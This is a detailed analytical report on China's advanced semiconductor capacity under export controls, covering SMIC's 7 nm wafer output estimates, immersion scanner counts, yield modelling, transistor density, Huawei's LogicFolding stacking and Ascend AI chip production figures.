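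UBS puts advanced chipmaking capacity at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

| Source | Period | Wafers per month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's industry source | 2023 | 35,000, about a third of them at 7 nm | SMIC's SN1 and SN2, at 14 nm and 7 nm |
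| Patel and colleagues | End of 2025 | 45,000 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 and 2027 | 60,000 and 80,000 | The same, forecast |
| UBS | 2025 | 30,000–50,000 | Several "advanced" factories |
| UBS | 2026 | 50,000–60,000 or more | The same, forecast |
| Nikkei | Early 2026 | Under 20,000 | Output at 7 nm and 5 nm, mostly SMIC's |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of advanced capacity can differ by a factor of three depending on whether "advanced" includes 14 nm chips. The 2023 figure from CSIS's source is 35,000 with 14 nm chips and about 12,000 without them. Production lines for 14 nm and 7 nm chips share most of their equipment, so estimates of what SMIC's machines could make at 7 nm will be much higher than estimates of what they actually make.

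UBS's estimate is the hardest to interpret. Tom's Hardware reads it as total capacity at 28 nm and below, in which case SMIC's 7 nm capacity must be considerably smaller. But the bank wrote of "capacity expansion", which could also mean the capacity added each year. That reading fits better with the Chinese target UBS gives of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. Adding about 40,000 in 2025 and 55,000 in each of the next two years would bring the total to 150,000. If the figures are instead totals, China would have to add about 100,000 in 2027 alone. Either way, UBS's range is not an estimate of SMIC's 7 nm capacity, even though it falls between the other two estimates.

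Nikkei and SemiAnalysis both count capacity at 7 nm and below, so node definitions should not explain the gap between their estimates. Both would include SMIC's newer, denser N+3 process, which *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes as 7 nm-class and others call 5 nm.

Part of the gap probably arises because one figure measures installed capacity and the other measures output. A new line takes several quarters to reach full production. Early in 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that some key equipment the company had bought in advance might not form production lines that year, because SMIC might not yet have the supporting equipment.

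The estimates may also cover different buildings. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its Beijing plants to make 7 nm and 14 nm chips, while SemiAnalysis counts advanced lines in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes two neighbouring factory buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. One is on the American blacklist for its work on advanced chips, but the other can import machines because it officially makes older chips. If wafers cross the bridge for some production steps, as SemiAnalysis suspects, outsiders can't tell how much advanced capacity either building has.

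### What SMIC's accounts suggest

SMIC's latest results do not break down its capacity by node. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 34 percent from a year earlier to $3.19 billion, and it used 97.3 percent of its capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). It could process the equivalent of 1.117 million 8-inch wafers a month, or about 496,000 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 60,000 for 2026 would be 12 percent of that capacity, and Nikkei's 20,000 would be 4 percent.

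SMIC calculates its 97.3 percent utilization rate by dividing the wafers it produced by its estimated capacity, which presumably excludes machines that are waiting for supporting equipment. The rate therefore does not show that SMIC's advanced lines are full.

SMIC's revenue allows a rough check on the estimates. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) reports that SMIC sold 3.03 million 8-inch equivalents in the quarter. The average price was about $1,008. If SMIC charged $10,000 for a 12-inch wafer at 7 nm, which is what CSIS thinks Apple once paid TSMC, selling 60,000 a month would have brought in $1.8 billion in the quarter, or 59 percent of wafer revenue. Everything else would have sold for about $480 per 8-inch equivalent, less than half the average. At 20,000 a month, the share would be 20 percent and the rest would have sold for about $850. The $10,000 price is a guess, and SMIC may charge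 Huawei much less, but the check suggests that SMIC was not selling 60,000 full-price 7 nm wafers a month in 2026.

A similar check makes Nikkei's figure look low. If Huawei still needed processors for 60 million phones a year and the yield were still 50 percent, the phones alone would take 18,000 wafers a month, leaving hardly any for AI chips, which SMIC also makes. The check doesn't disprove Nikkei's figure, because yield may well have improved since 2023 and Huawei may sell fewer of these phones. SMIC's production at 7 nm and below was probably between 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month in 2026, but the evidence for this range is thin.

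### Hua Hong and the factories linked to Huawei

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is preparing to make 7 nm chips at Fab 6, a Shanghai plant that has made 22 nm and 28 nm chips until now. The company planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' sources cited in Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Huawei has worked with Hua Hong on the process, with support from the toolmaker SiCarrier. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC after the United States blacklisted it in 2023, is using the line for test production.

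Reuters could not establish whose machines Hua Hong's 7 nm line uses or how well it works. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is plausibly adopting SMIC's process and may be using older ASML scanners. Even if Hua Hong meets its target, it will add less than a tenth to SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC in 2026. It matters more as a second source of 7 nm chips, since Fab 6 shows that a 28 nm factory can move to 7 nm.

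Huawei's own network of chip companies has spent billions of dollars on foreign machines but has so far shown little sign of large-scale 7 nm production. According to TrendForce's summary of a Nikkei report, one of these companies, Pengxinwei, has become a base for Huawei's chip research and pilot lines, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports that Huawei's factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. Six months later, Reuters still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm chips.

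These factories therefore explain very little of the difference between the estimates. SemiAnalysis leaves them out of its estimate of 45,000, and Nikkei's figure is mostly SMIC's output. They will matter more to estimates for 2027 and later if Huawei gets its pilot lines into full production.

### How many wafers the scanners could support

Another way to judge capacity is to count immersion scanners and work out how many wafers they could expose. The formula is:

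$$\text{wafers per month} = \frac{\text{scanners} \times \text{wafers per hour} \times \text{hours per month} \times \text{share of time in use}}{\text{immersion exposures per wafer}}$$

"Wafers per hour" here means single passes through a scanner. A wafer that needs 35 immersion exposures goes through 35 times, with etching, deposition and cleaning in between.

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, made one of the first public calculations of this kind. They had heard that SMIC would have 15 ASML immersion scanners in its first 7 nm factory by mid-2024. ASML advertises up to 330 wafers an hour for its latest NXT:1980 model, but they halved this to 165 because they assumed that SMIC gives each exposure twice as much light as ASML does in its tests, which takes longer. They also assumed 60 immersion exposures per wafer. A month has about 730 hours, which gives 15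 × 165 × 730 / 60, or about 30,000 wafers a month.

The calculation's figure of 60 exposures is probably too high, which lowers the result, because Patel and colleagues count only about 40 critical layers and say that older or simpler scanners can print some of the others. But the result of 30,000 also assumes that scanners never stop for maintenance, calibration or a missing batch of wafers, which raises it.

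If, for illustration, a scanner processes 275 wafers an hour and prints 70 percent of the time, and each wafer needs 35 immersion exposures, the scanner supports about 4,000 wafers a month. The table compares this case with the 2023 calculation and with a cautious case that keeps the 2023 calculation's lower speed and 60 exposures but allows for stoppages. The last three columns show how many scanners SMIC would need to reach Nikkei's figure, SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 and the Chinese target.

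| Case | Wafers per hour | Time in use | Exposures | Wafers a month per scanner | Scanners for 20,000 | For 60,000 | For 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 275 | 70% | 35 | 4,015 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2023 | 165 | 100% | 60 | 2,008 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Cautious | 165 | 70% | 60 | 1,405 | 15 | 43 | 72 |

The 15 scanners in SMIC's first 7 nm factory could thus support about 21,000 wafers a month in the cautious case or 60,000 in the illustration, so even an exact scanner count would not be enough to determine SMIC's capacity. The two results differ by roughly as much as Nikkei's figure and SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026.

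### How many scanners China has

The most detailed recent count is in *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, 70 percent of them to China, and Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that Chinese companies acquired close to 90. Each scanner could make 2.4 million passes a year if it ran nonstop at 275 wafers an hour. They estimate that these 90 machines alone could sustain "several million" wafer starts at the 7 nm level, presumably per year.

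In the illustration above, 90 scanners support 361,000 wafers a month, or 4.3 million a year, which agrees with the think tank's estimate of "several million". In the cautious case they support 126,000 a month, or 1.5 million a year, so the estimate depends on fairly generous assumptions. But even the cautious result, which counts only a single year's scanner purchases, is about twice SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC in 2026.

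Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China has "several hundred" immersion scanners in total, but they don't show how they counted them. The number is plausible, since Chinese companies bought about 90 in 2024 alone. A figure of 600 DUV machines for China by 2025, which circulated in 2023, came from a mistranslation. ASML told Tom's Hardware that it was aiming for the capacity to build 600 a year for the whole world (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, 2023).

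The count's more serious weakness as a measure of AI-chip capacity is that it covers every Chinese buyer, and most of these scanners probably print memory chips or 28 nm logic. The memory maker CXMT alone expects to start about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and it also relies on immersion multi-patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Assuming 20 immersion exposures per wafer, CXMT would need about 50 scanners running at the speed used in the illustration. The article predicts that scanners will be the limit on CXMT's growth.

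SMIC had well over 30 advanced ASML immersion scanners across all its nodes in 2023, according to Patel and colleagues. Thirty scanners used only for 7 nm chips would support about 42,000 wafers a month in the cautious case and 120,000 in the illustration. SMIC has had time to add more scanners since then, at least for factories that officially make older chips.

Chinese factories can also raise output without buying new scanners. They have spent the past two years upgrading machines through unofficial suppliers, according to *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* (Tom's Hardware). A faster wafer stage, for instance, increases the wafers per hour in the formula.

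### What limits SMIC's output

The number of scanners in China does not seem to be limiting SMIC to 20,000 or 45,000 advanced wafers a month. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, with very high yield, on scanners of the same NXT:1980 series. In the illustration, that output would take only 25 scanners. On the estimates above, SMIC has between a fifth and a little under half of the 7 nm capacity TSMC once had, and a smaller share of its chips work.

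(For the two companies as a whole, the gap is smaller. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month at all nodes, according to heise, against SMIC's 496,000. But heise also counts TSMC, which now makes 2 nm chips, as three generations ahead, so comparing wafer numbers greatly understates its lead in computing power.)

Zhao's remark about missing supporting equipment is the most direct evidence that other machines limit SMIC. He blamed "external factors", which probably means export controls, but he didn't name the machines, say who makes them or confirm that they were for advanced lines. In 2023 Patel and colleagues argued that the controls on such equipment were almost meaningless, because SMIC could order it for 28 nm production and use it at 7 nm. One of CSIS's industry sources called the illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", but others said the rumours of whole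 machines being diverted were entirely false. The expensive machines SMIC has standing idle suggest that it can't get everything it wants by mislabelling orders.

A shortage of supplies such as photoresist could also limit output, even if the number of machines stayed the same. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies make under 1 percent of the photoresist for immersion lithography, and that four Japanese companies hold 72.5 percent of the wider market for photoresists that work with 193 nm light. Photoresist spoils, so factories can't stockpile it for years as they can scanners.

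SMIC also has to choose what to make on its working lines. A wafer holds about 550 phone processors but only about 60 dies as large as Nvidia's H100. Small phone chips suffer less from defects and are therefore more profitable, so SMIC gives Ascend a relatively small share of its capacity, according to Patel and colleagues. They calculate that at most 20,000 wafers a month would give Huawei millions of Ascend dies a month. That seems too high, since 20,000 wafers with 80 dies each would yield 1.6 million dies even if every one worked. Huawei could free up wafers by selling fewer phones, while other Chinese phone makers continue to buy processors made by TSMC.

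Analysts disagree about whether advanced wafers are scarce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than chip design. SemiAnalysis and the research institute Epoch AI think high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production more than wafers do. Both views can be right if Huawei gets most of SMIC's advanced wafers and its smaller rivals have to compete for the rest.

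### Can China reach 100,000 wafers a month?

By Nikkei's figures, China would have to add capacity for 80,000 wafers a month by early 2028 at the latest. SMIC expected to add about 40,000 a month (in 12-inch equivalents) in 2026, across all nodes. It added 8,000 in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026), and its third-quarter results imply about 9,000 more. At this pace, SMIC would need about two years to add 80,000, even if all the new capacity were for 7 nm chips.

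Much of the new capacity is probably for older chips. Zhao said that orders for power-management chips had filled SMIC's capacity for them until the end of 2027, and that AI data centres were driving demand for such supporting chips. He also attributed the unexpectedly high third-quarter demand to power, memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). SMIC is under sanctions and has good reason not to mention AI processors, so his list may be incomplete. But *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) also interprets Chinese chipmakers' results for the first half of 2026 as a success with older chips that did not close the gap in advanced ones.

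The target is more realistic if SemiAnalysis is right about the starting point. SMIC would then reach 80,000 in 2027, and Hua Hong and Huawei's factories would have to supply the remaining 20,000. China has enough scanners for this even in the cautious case, which requires 72, although it would have to divert some from making other products.

Some of Nikkei's sources say China's longer-term goal is another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. That would take about 125 more scanners in the illustration and 356 in the cautious case. Buying that many at the 2024 rate would take between one and a half and four years, if all of them went to advanced logic. Denser processes would need even more exposures per wafer. If ASML had to stop selling immersion scanners to China, the restrictions on lithography machines would be a crucial bottleneck for the 2030 goal. AI Futures Project calls them a crucial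 bottleneck for China's AI chips, but that seems wrong for SMIC's present output, at least if it refers to the number of immersion scanners.

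## How do the controls affect yield and chip performance?

SMIC has probably lost more than half of its Ascend dies to defects, and even its best process fits only half as many transistors per square millimetre as the process used to make Nvidia's newest chips. The Dutch refusal to license EUV scanners explains much of the density gap. It explains less of the low yield, because TSMC made 7 nm chips without EUV with very high yields.

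### How extra exposures spoil dies

Factories lose dies mainly to particles and patterning errors. A particle can break a wire or connect two that should be separate. A pattern that is slightly misplaced or the wrong width can make the circuit fail or run too slowly. Multi-patterning increases both risks because it adds more patterns that have to line up and more steps that can leave particles on the wafer.

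SMIC's N+3 process, which it uses for the Ascend 950, depends on multi-patterning even more than N+2 did. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut through an N+3 phone processor and found that its finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm. One side-wall cycle can't go below 36 nm, so SMIC apparently runs two. The wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which suggests that the lines made from one original pattern aren't identical. On TSMC's N6, a comparable process that does use EUV, the finest wires repeat about every 40 nm and need only one such cycle.

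Weak inspection makes these problems last longer. Engineers raise yield by finding defects, tracing them to a machine and fixing it. If their instruments miss a small defect, they may discover it only when finished dies fail an electrical test, after the same fault has spoiled thousands more wafers. American rules already covered KLA's inspection tools in 2022. The Dutch and Japanese controls on such instruments date only from spring 2025, so they can't explain low yields reported before then.

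### Why large dies suffer most

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on a wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die:

$$Y = e^{-A \cdot D}$$

*Y* is the share of dies that work, *A* is the area of a die, and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A die has *A·D* fatal defects on average, and the formula gives the probability that it has none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a yield of 70 percent becomes 49 percent.

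Epoch AI applies this model to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm², and assumes that 70 percent of the dies work. *D* is then −ln(0.70)/137, or about 0.0026 per mm², which is one fatal defect for every 384 mm². For an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a scanner can print, the result is:

$$Y = e^{-800 \times 0.0026} \approx 0.12$$

Only 12 percent of such dies would work. Huawei's AI chips use somewhat smaller dies, with two logic dies of about 665 mm² each in the Ascend 910C and two of about 400 mm² each in the 950. At the same defect density, their yields would be 18 and 35 percent. A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so it would produce roughly 14 good dies for the 910C or 50 for the 950. The smaller design therefore gets a little over twice as much working silicon area from each wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is probably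 why Huawei shrank the dies, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

The results are very sensitive to the assumed 70 percent:

| Assumed yield of the phone die | 910C die yield | Good 910C dies per wafer | 950 die yield | Good 950 dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 3 | 13% | 19 |
| 70% | 18% | 14 | 35% | 50 |
| 80% | 34% | 27 | 52% | 75 |
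| 90% | 60% | 48 | 74% | 105 |

The model's estimate of how many dies Huawei can sell is probably too low. An AI die contains many copies of the same computing core, so a designer can switch off a broken one and sell the chip as a slower product. Tom's Hardware mentions this option for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei. About a fifth of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon reportedly meet their targets. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies undamaged than randomly scattered defects would. However, SMIC makes the phone processor in the example with N+2 and the 950 with N+3, a newer process that may well have a higher defect density.

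### Reported Ascend yields

TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) cited Reuters' figure of about 20 percent for the 910C's yield. Three months later, Financial Times sources put the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips at close to 40 percent, up from 20 percent about a year before, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. Either yield doubled within a few months or the Reuters figure was already old. Tsai and Li add in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that the improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.

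The investment bank Morgan Stanley was less optimistic. It expected a yield of 30 percent for the 910B at the end of 2025 and 70 percent by 2027, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The forecast became public through a snippet on social media.

The last column of this table shows the equivalent yield for a 137 mm² phone die, calculated with the yield model by assuming that each figure is the yield of a 665 mm² die.

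| Date of report | Chip | Yield | What it measures | Equivalent for a phone die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (Reuters) | 910C | About 20% | Unclear | 72% |
| February 2025 (Financial Times) | 910C | Close to 40% | Dies or finished packages | 83% |
| 2025 (Morgan Stanley) | 910B | 30% at the end of 2025 | Probably dies | 78% |
| 2025 (Morgan Stanley) | 910B | 70% by 2027, forecast | Probably dies | 93% |

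Epoch AI's assumption of 70 percent for a phone die therefore fits the 2024 report well but looks pessimistic beside the later ones.

The Financial Times figure of 40 percent is hard to interpret because it covers "functional chips", which could mean individual dies or finished 910C packages, each containing two dies. Epoch AI's production model assumes that 80 percent of packages survive assembly. On that assumption, if the 40 percent counts finished packages and Huawei tests the dies before joining them, the die yield would be about 50 percent. It is also unclear whose yield the figure measures, because Tsai and Li describe the 910C as an SMIC product, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies inside one.

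Yields have probably improved since 2024, but there is no good figure for the Ascend 950. Wccftech reported that a user of the Chinese social network Weibo claimed yields of 60 to 70 percent for SMIC's "5 nm" process, and that others disputed the claim. Even if it were true, little can be inferred from it about AI chip yields, because it didn't include a die size. For example, a yield of 65 percent on a 137 mm² phone die corresponds to about 28 percent on a 400 mm² die.

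SMIC has had practice with small dies. Huawei announced in October 2026 that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. SMIC's profits are a less useful guide to its yields. Its gross margin fell from 22.6 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 19.2 percent a year later, and TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) reports that the Chinese outlet Sina blamed low 7 nm yields. SMIC mainly blamed depreciation, which is at least as plausible because the company was opening new factories.

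### The eight-month production cycle

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend processors, while TSMC takes about three for similar nodes (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

Multi-patterning can explain only part of the five-month difference. If each extra exposure, with its etching, cleaning and waiting, took a day and a half, SMIC would need about 100 extra exposures to add five months. Queues for scarce or broken machines are a more likely cause. The estimate also covers the time through the end of packaging, so it may include months when good dies waited for HBM.

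A longer production cycle does not lower output when production is steady. A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month still finishes 10,000 a month, minus any it scraps, but it has 80,000 in progress if the cycle takes eight months, compared with 30,000 if it takes three. The delay matters more when output is growing, because a wafer that SMIC starts in May does not yield chips until January. A longer cycle also slows learning, because engineers who change an early step wait longer to see whether more dies work.

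### Controls or inexperience?

Patel and colleagues blame SMIC's poor yields on an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies, but don't say how much each contributes.

The yield model gives a rough estimate of how die size affects yield. Even a mature process with 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre would lose about half of all 665 mm² dies and a third of all 400 mm² dies before any salvage. In Epoch AI's example, SMIC has 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which lowers the yield of the larger die from 51 to 18 percent. Only this further drop could be due to controls or inexperience.

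The lack of EUV is probably not the main cause of low yields at N+2, since TSMC's first 7 nm generation also worked without it, as heise points out. But TSMC could buy any American machine and have its maker's engineers tune it, while SMIC's advanced factories lost most of that help in 2022. The American rules could therefore have lowered N+2 yields more than the Dutch and Japanese ones did. The American rules also prolong SMIC's inexperience, so it is hard to separate their effect on yields from that of inexperience.

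Morgan Stanley forecasts that SMIC's yield will reach 70 percent by 2027. If it does so under the same controls, inexperience must have caused most of the earlier shortfall. However, a 70 percent yield on a die of this size requires about 0.05 fatal defects per square centimetre, half the figure assumed above for a mature process. The bank may be counting partly defective dies as good, or it may be too optimistic.

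The lack of EUV probably matters more for N+3 than for SMIC's earlier processes. TSMC never had to make chips this dense with immersion scanners alone, so its 7 nm yields are no longer a fair comparison. A teardown can show the extra patterning steps but not how many dies those steps ruined, and SMIC does not publish its yields.

### The density limit

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Analysts calculate these densities from the sizes of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate and a flip-flop, which stores one bit. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113.4 million and TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million, so SMIC has caught up with a TSMC process that is several generations old. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds N+3 well short of the leading commercial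 5 nm processes.

An older process also uses more energy for the same work. In the phone chip that Ahmad and Wagner examined, Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores draws 1 watt and does 20 percent more integer work. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better core design.

Among AI chips, Nvidia's H100 from 2022 is a useful comparison because its single die has about the same area as the 950's two dies together. TSMC makes the H100 on a version of its 5 nm process, which has a density of around 138 million transistors per square millimetre. If performance depended only on the number of transistors, the 950 would reach about 82 percent of the H100's performance. The 950DT version delivers about half in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the chip's design, its clock speed and the power it can use. Clock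 speed and power also depend partly on SMIC's process.

SMIC can still pack transistors more densely. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, and that N+5 could reach 163.6 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. N+4 would need the two-cycle patterning on more layers, which would raise costs and leave less room for error. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030.

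Access to EUV would have spared SMIC much of the multi-patterning that now makes each further advance so difficult, but it would not by itself have closed the gap with TSMC, because SMIC was already at least two years behind in 2020.

### Smaller dies and larger packages

Huawei's first response is to build each chip from smaller dies, as in the 950. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes this as a way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields and large volumes. It limits performance, because the 950 has 800 mm² of logic, compared with 1,330 mm² in the 910C. Nvidia's B300 has two dies of roughly the maximum size and, on paper, 6.75 times the 950's performance in 4-bit arithmetic.

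Huawei plans to make up for this by putting more silicon in each package. It plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in 2028. Epoch AI expects the move to N+4 to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent over that period. To quadruple performance, Huawei would need a further 3.3-fold gain from larger dies, more dies or better design.

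Larger packages are also more likely to fail during assembly. The 950DT has two compute dies and, in its smaller-memory version, four memory stacks. If each of these six parts survived assembly 98 percent of the time, 89 percent of packages would work. With twice as many parts, 78 percent would work, and each failure would waste twice as much scarce silicon and memory. China's packaging companies are experienced, so building larger packages is a more realistic plan than relying on denser transistors. But TSMC is enlarging its packages too, from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

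### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic vertically, an approach it calls LogicFolding. A factory polishes two dies, turns them face to face and joins their matching copper pads directly, a process called hybrid bonding. Signals can then travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die. Shorter wires need fewer amplifying circuits, which saves power and allows higher clock speeds.

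The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor in Huawei's Mate 90 series. According to 凤凰网's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026), Huawei says the chip family has over 50 million bonds and 53.5 percent higher transistor density, and that the processor's top clock speed is 12.7 percent higher. Die photographs described in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show two dies of about 121 mm² each. One commentator identified the processes as N+3 for the logic die and N+2 for the memory die. Because Huawei used the chip only in its most expensive phones, the commentator suspected that package yield was still low.

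Huawei reports that LogicFolding raises density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, using a more generous counting method than the one behind the figures above. Two layers of silicon share that footprint, so each averages 119 million per square millimetre, about 23 percent less than before. LogicFolding therefore fits more transistors into a small space but doesn't get more of them from a wafer, which makes it a poor answer to a shortage of wafers.

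The first version also folds little logic. Its lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). AMD already sells processors with stacked cache. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* calls LogicFolding rebranded advanced packaging and notes that cost and heat have held back similar ideas for five decades. This criticism seems a bit harsh for a product that has gone on sale, but it is a fair warning about AI chips.

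Huawei expects the first folded Ascend, the 990, around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Epoch AI attributes the wait to die size and heat. With its assumed defect density, about half of all two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of stacks of 800 mm² dies. These figures assume that a factory bonds whole wafers, which pairs good dies with bad ones. Testing dies first and bonding them one by one would avoid most of the loss, though Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding relies mainly on whole-wafer bonding. An Ascend also produces more heat, since it draws hundreds of watts compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

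Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, on a much denser 1.6 nm-class process. The forecast relies on both companies' roadmaps, which may slip, but a delay at Nvidia would have to last years to put Huawei ahead.

The Dutch and Japanese controls hardly affect two-layer stacking. Epoch AI lists most of the necessary bonding machines as uncontrolled, including those made by the Dutch company Besi. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Tokyo Electron is also allowed to sell China the machines that etch vertical connections through a die, while Lam is not. The controls matter more for stacks of three or more layers, which need more vertical connections, because the deposition machines that fill these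 connections with copper are restricted.

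## How many Ascend chips has Huawei made, and what limited the number?

Huawei probably made about 500,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, and it may make 1.5 million in 2026. Many of the earlier chips contain processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so the 2024 and 2025 totals are a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make with the machines they have. As Huawei uses up its stocks of these foreign parts, its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to be worse than its shortage of dies made by SMIC.

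### The competing counts

The most detailed counts come from SemiAnalysis. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. Epoch AI puts the 2025 total at 800,000, but this is only weak confirmation because its estimate relies on several of SemiAnalysis's figures.

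American officials have given both a much lower figure and a much higher one. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Six months later, White House officials reportedly expected Huawei's capacity for the 910C to reach "a few million" in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes that estimate in a letter questioning the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Neither estimate is disinterested, because the low one suggested that the controls were working and the high one helped to justify the H200 sales.

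| Source | Year | Ascend chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | Chips shipped |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Chips shipped, partly a forecast |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Chips produced |
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 | "Production capacity" |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | What Chinese-made HBM would allow |
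| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Chips produced, from all sources of memory |
| White House officials | 2026 | "A few million" | Capacity for the 910C |

Epoch AI's figure for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. In 4-bit performance, that equals 420,000 to 1.08 million Ascend 950s.

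### Dies, packages and "production"

Some of the confusion about chip counts comes from counting dies as chips. A 910B holds one processor die and a 910C holds two, so the 805,000 chips of 2025 contain about 1.46 million dies. At the 80 percent packaging yield Epoch AI uses, Huawei would have needed 1.8 million good dies to make them. But confusing dies with chips changes a count by a factor of two at most, so it can't fully explain why Kessler's figure is only a quarter of the other estimates for 2025.

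The larger difference is probably in what counts as production. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He may have meant only the chips for which SMIC could make the dies, not those that Huawei assembled from stockpiled parts. Making 200,000 910Cs takes about 500,000 good dies. At 14 good dies per wafer, the yield in Epoch AI's example, SMIC would need 3,000 wafers a month, which is believable for early 2025.

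Patel and colleagues think 200,000 is far too low even for SMIC alone. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. At 14 good dies per wafer, this would take 15,000 wafers a month, a third of the advanced capacity they credit SMIC with. But they say SMIC gives Ascend a relatively low share of its capacity, so they must either be assuming much better yields or including dies from TSMC. SMIC could have made anywhere between half a million and 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025.

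### Dies from Taiwan, memory from South Korea

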